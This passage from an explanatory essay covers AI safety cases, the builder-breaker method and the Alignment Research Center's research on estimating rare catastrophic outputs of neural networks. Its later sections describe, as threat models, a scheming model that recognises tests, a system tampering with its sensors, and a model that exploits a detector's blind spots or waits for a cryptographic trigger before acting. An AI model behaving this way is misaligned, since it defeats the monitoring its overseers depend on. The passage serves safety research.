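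Navaie would rather not set a numerical target for alignment. Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures makes sense because engineers know how aircraft fail and have records of how often. Alignment researchers lack both that knowledge and those records, and the systems they study keep changing. Navaie instead proposes requiring stronger evidence for a claim as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse. That seems sensible, but a manager would still have to decide when the evidence was strong enough.

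### A defeater in the builder's game

In the other direction, the breaker has to turn an engineer's doubt into a story. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list doubts about sensors that use machine learning in their templates for arguing that autonomous vehicles are safe. One doubt, that the performance metrics "fail to adequately measure safety", is hard to dispute when worded this way but also hard to use.

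To win a round with it, the breaker would have to describe a car that scores well but is dangerous. The same report cites an image-recognition program that found at least 87 per cent of traffic lights in a test. Two cars could both score exactly 87 per cent and fail in different ways. One misses about one image in eight at random, and nearly always detects the light in the next image, a fraction of a second later. The other misses lights only in low sun, but then it misses the same red light in image after image until it has driven through the junction. The second car is a counterexample to the claim that a score of 87 per cent makes a car safe.

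The story makes explicit an assumption in the original doubt, that the errors are spread out over time. An engineer can now measure how long the sensor keeps missing the same light. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the same distinction in a note on self-driving cars, where a misreading that lasts a single image may be a harmless "blip".

Treating defeaters as counterexamples hides how much each doubt matters. The templates pair each doubt with possible remedies, which range from an extra check in the test process to "Further research". Some of the doubts are probably minor for a given vehicle, but once each is written as a consistent story about a crash, they all count equally. An improvement that removes nine tenths of the dangerous cases gets no credit, because the breaker can use one that remains.

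Some doubts can't be translated into counterexamples at all. A reviewer might notice that the test results in the file are from another version of the software, a doubt that Rushby would not let engineers accept. A breaker could try to imagine a world in which the old version is sound and the new one has a fatal bug. But that world was just as possible before anyone noticed the mix-up, and it would still be possible if the results were from the right version. The imagined world therefore leaves out the only thing the reviewer discovered, that this file contains results from the wrong version.

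The same goes for the Nimrod's leak records, or a tool that logs the wrong blocks of a program. Both involve undermining defeaters about evidence already collected, and people settle them by checking. The builder and the breaker argue about strategies before there is any evidence, so they have nothing to check. The lack of evidence isn't a fault when the method is used to invent strategies, but it would be if a company treated success in the game as permission to deploy a system.

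### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some of the researchers who developed the builder-breaker method have since looked for a way to estimate the probability of failures that nobody has seen. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* begins with an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything catastrophic, such as a design for a doomsday device. A second program, the catastrophe detector, checks its suggestions. The researchers want to know how likely the detector is to flag the assistant's suggestion when the input is drawn at random from a specified source. If that probability is one in a trillion, testing a billion inputs has only a 0.1 per cent chance of producing even one flagged suggestion.

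The hope is to calculate the probability from the network's internals. Suppose the detector flags an input only when 20 features are active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and calculating it doesn't require finding a dangerous input.

This would give an engineer a value for p that covers failures no test had found, which are the ones the breaker cares about. It might also help with the SmartVault. Even a very skilled thief, or the AI system itself, might bungle the tampering one time in a trillion and get caught. If researchers could estimate that probability and train the system to reduce it, they might teach it to protect its sensors without any examples of sophisticated tampering. Likewise, a scheming model that almost always recognises a test should occasionally fail to recognise one. The estimate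 could be imprecise, because it would only need to show that the model sometimes chooses to do harm.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reported the first experiments, which used small language models with one, two or four layers. The experiments estimated how often a model would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The best methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token and then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. This works, but it still depends on finding such inputs, which the Alignment Research Center wanted to avoid.

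A rival method splits the model's activations for each ordinary input into a part that favours the chosen token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. Ten thousand inputs give 100 million combinations, and a few of those may produce the token even if none of the inputs did. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the method removes the correlation between the two parts, but that they can still depend on each other in other ways, which can bias the estimate.

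In 2025 the researchers settled on a more concrete goal, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks produce. In May 2026 they reached it for one simple class of networks, multilayer perceptrons with random weights, which are plain networks of fully connected layers (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

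The method starts with the averages and variances of the input distribution, and some numbers for how far that distribution departs from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes these values until it reaches the output, without ever running the network on an input. For a network with n units per layer and an error of about ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best new method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, and it requires the function that each unit applies to be a polynomial. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, which used a more common function, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy.

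The new method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. N samples are nearly useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N. For example, an event with probability 1/(100N) appears in only about one set of N samples in a hundred. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new method sometimes came within 30 per cent of the true value at such probabilities, using about as much computation as sampling.

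Deployed networks, however, are trained rather than random, and training creates exactly the kind of structure that the method leaves out. The researchers say they will have to adapt the method. One of the models in *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained models, has only 432 parameters, but the researchers would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on it. An engineer preparing a safety case for a current language model therefore can't use these estimates yet.

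Even if the method worked on trained networks, a breaker would object that the 20 features might not be independent. If they are always active together, the probability of catastrophe is one in 100, not 10⁻⁴⁰, just as ice that blocks all five sensors invalidates the calculation for the two-fault system. The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how an estimator could miss this. One layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers agree. The answers always agree, but an estimator that works layer by layer and can't follow the calculation will treat them as two coin tosses and put the chance of agreement at 50 per cent.

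The researchers also accept that no efficient method is likely to give accurate estimates for every network, since the general problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of notoriously difficult problems. They hope an estimator can still be accurate for a trained model if it uses all the information that went into training it. Their goal is for the estimator to beat random sampling on any trained network, so they apply the breaker's demand for success in every case to the estimator. The model only needs a low enough probability of catastrophe.

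Two of the gaps are in the definition of that probability. It counts only catastrophes that the detector has some chance of recognising, so a model that knows what the detector can never notice could do harm and still get a low estimate. It also depends on the source of the inputs. A model might plan to act only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which it expects somebody to publish one day. If the testers can't produce the solution, their inputs may never include it, and the estimate will be close to zero. To correct the estimate, they would need to know what the model expects to see, and getting a model to reveal that is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.
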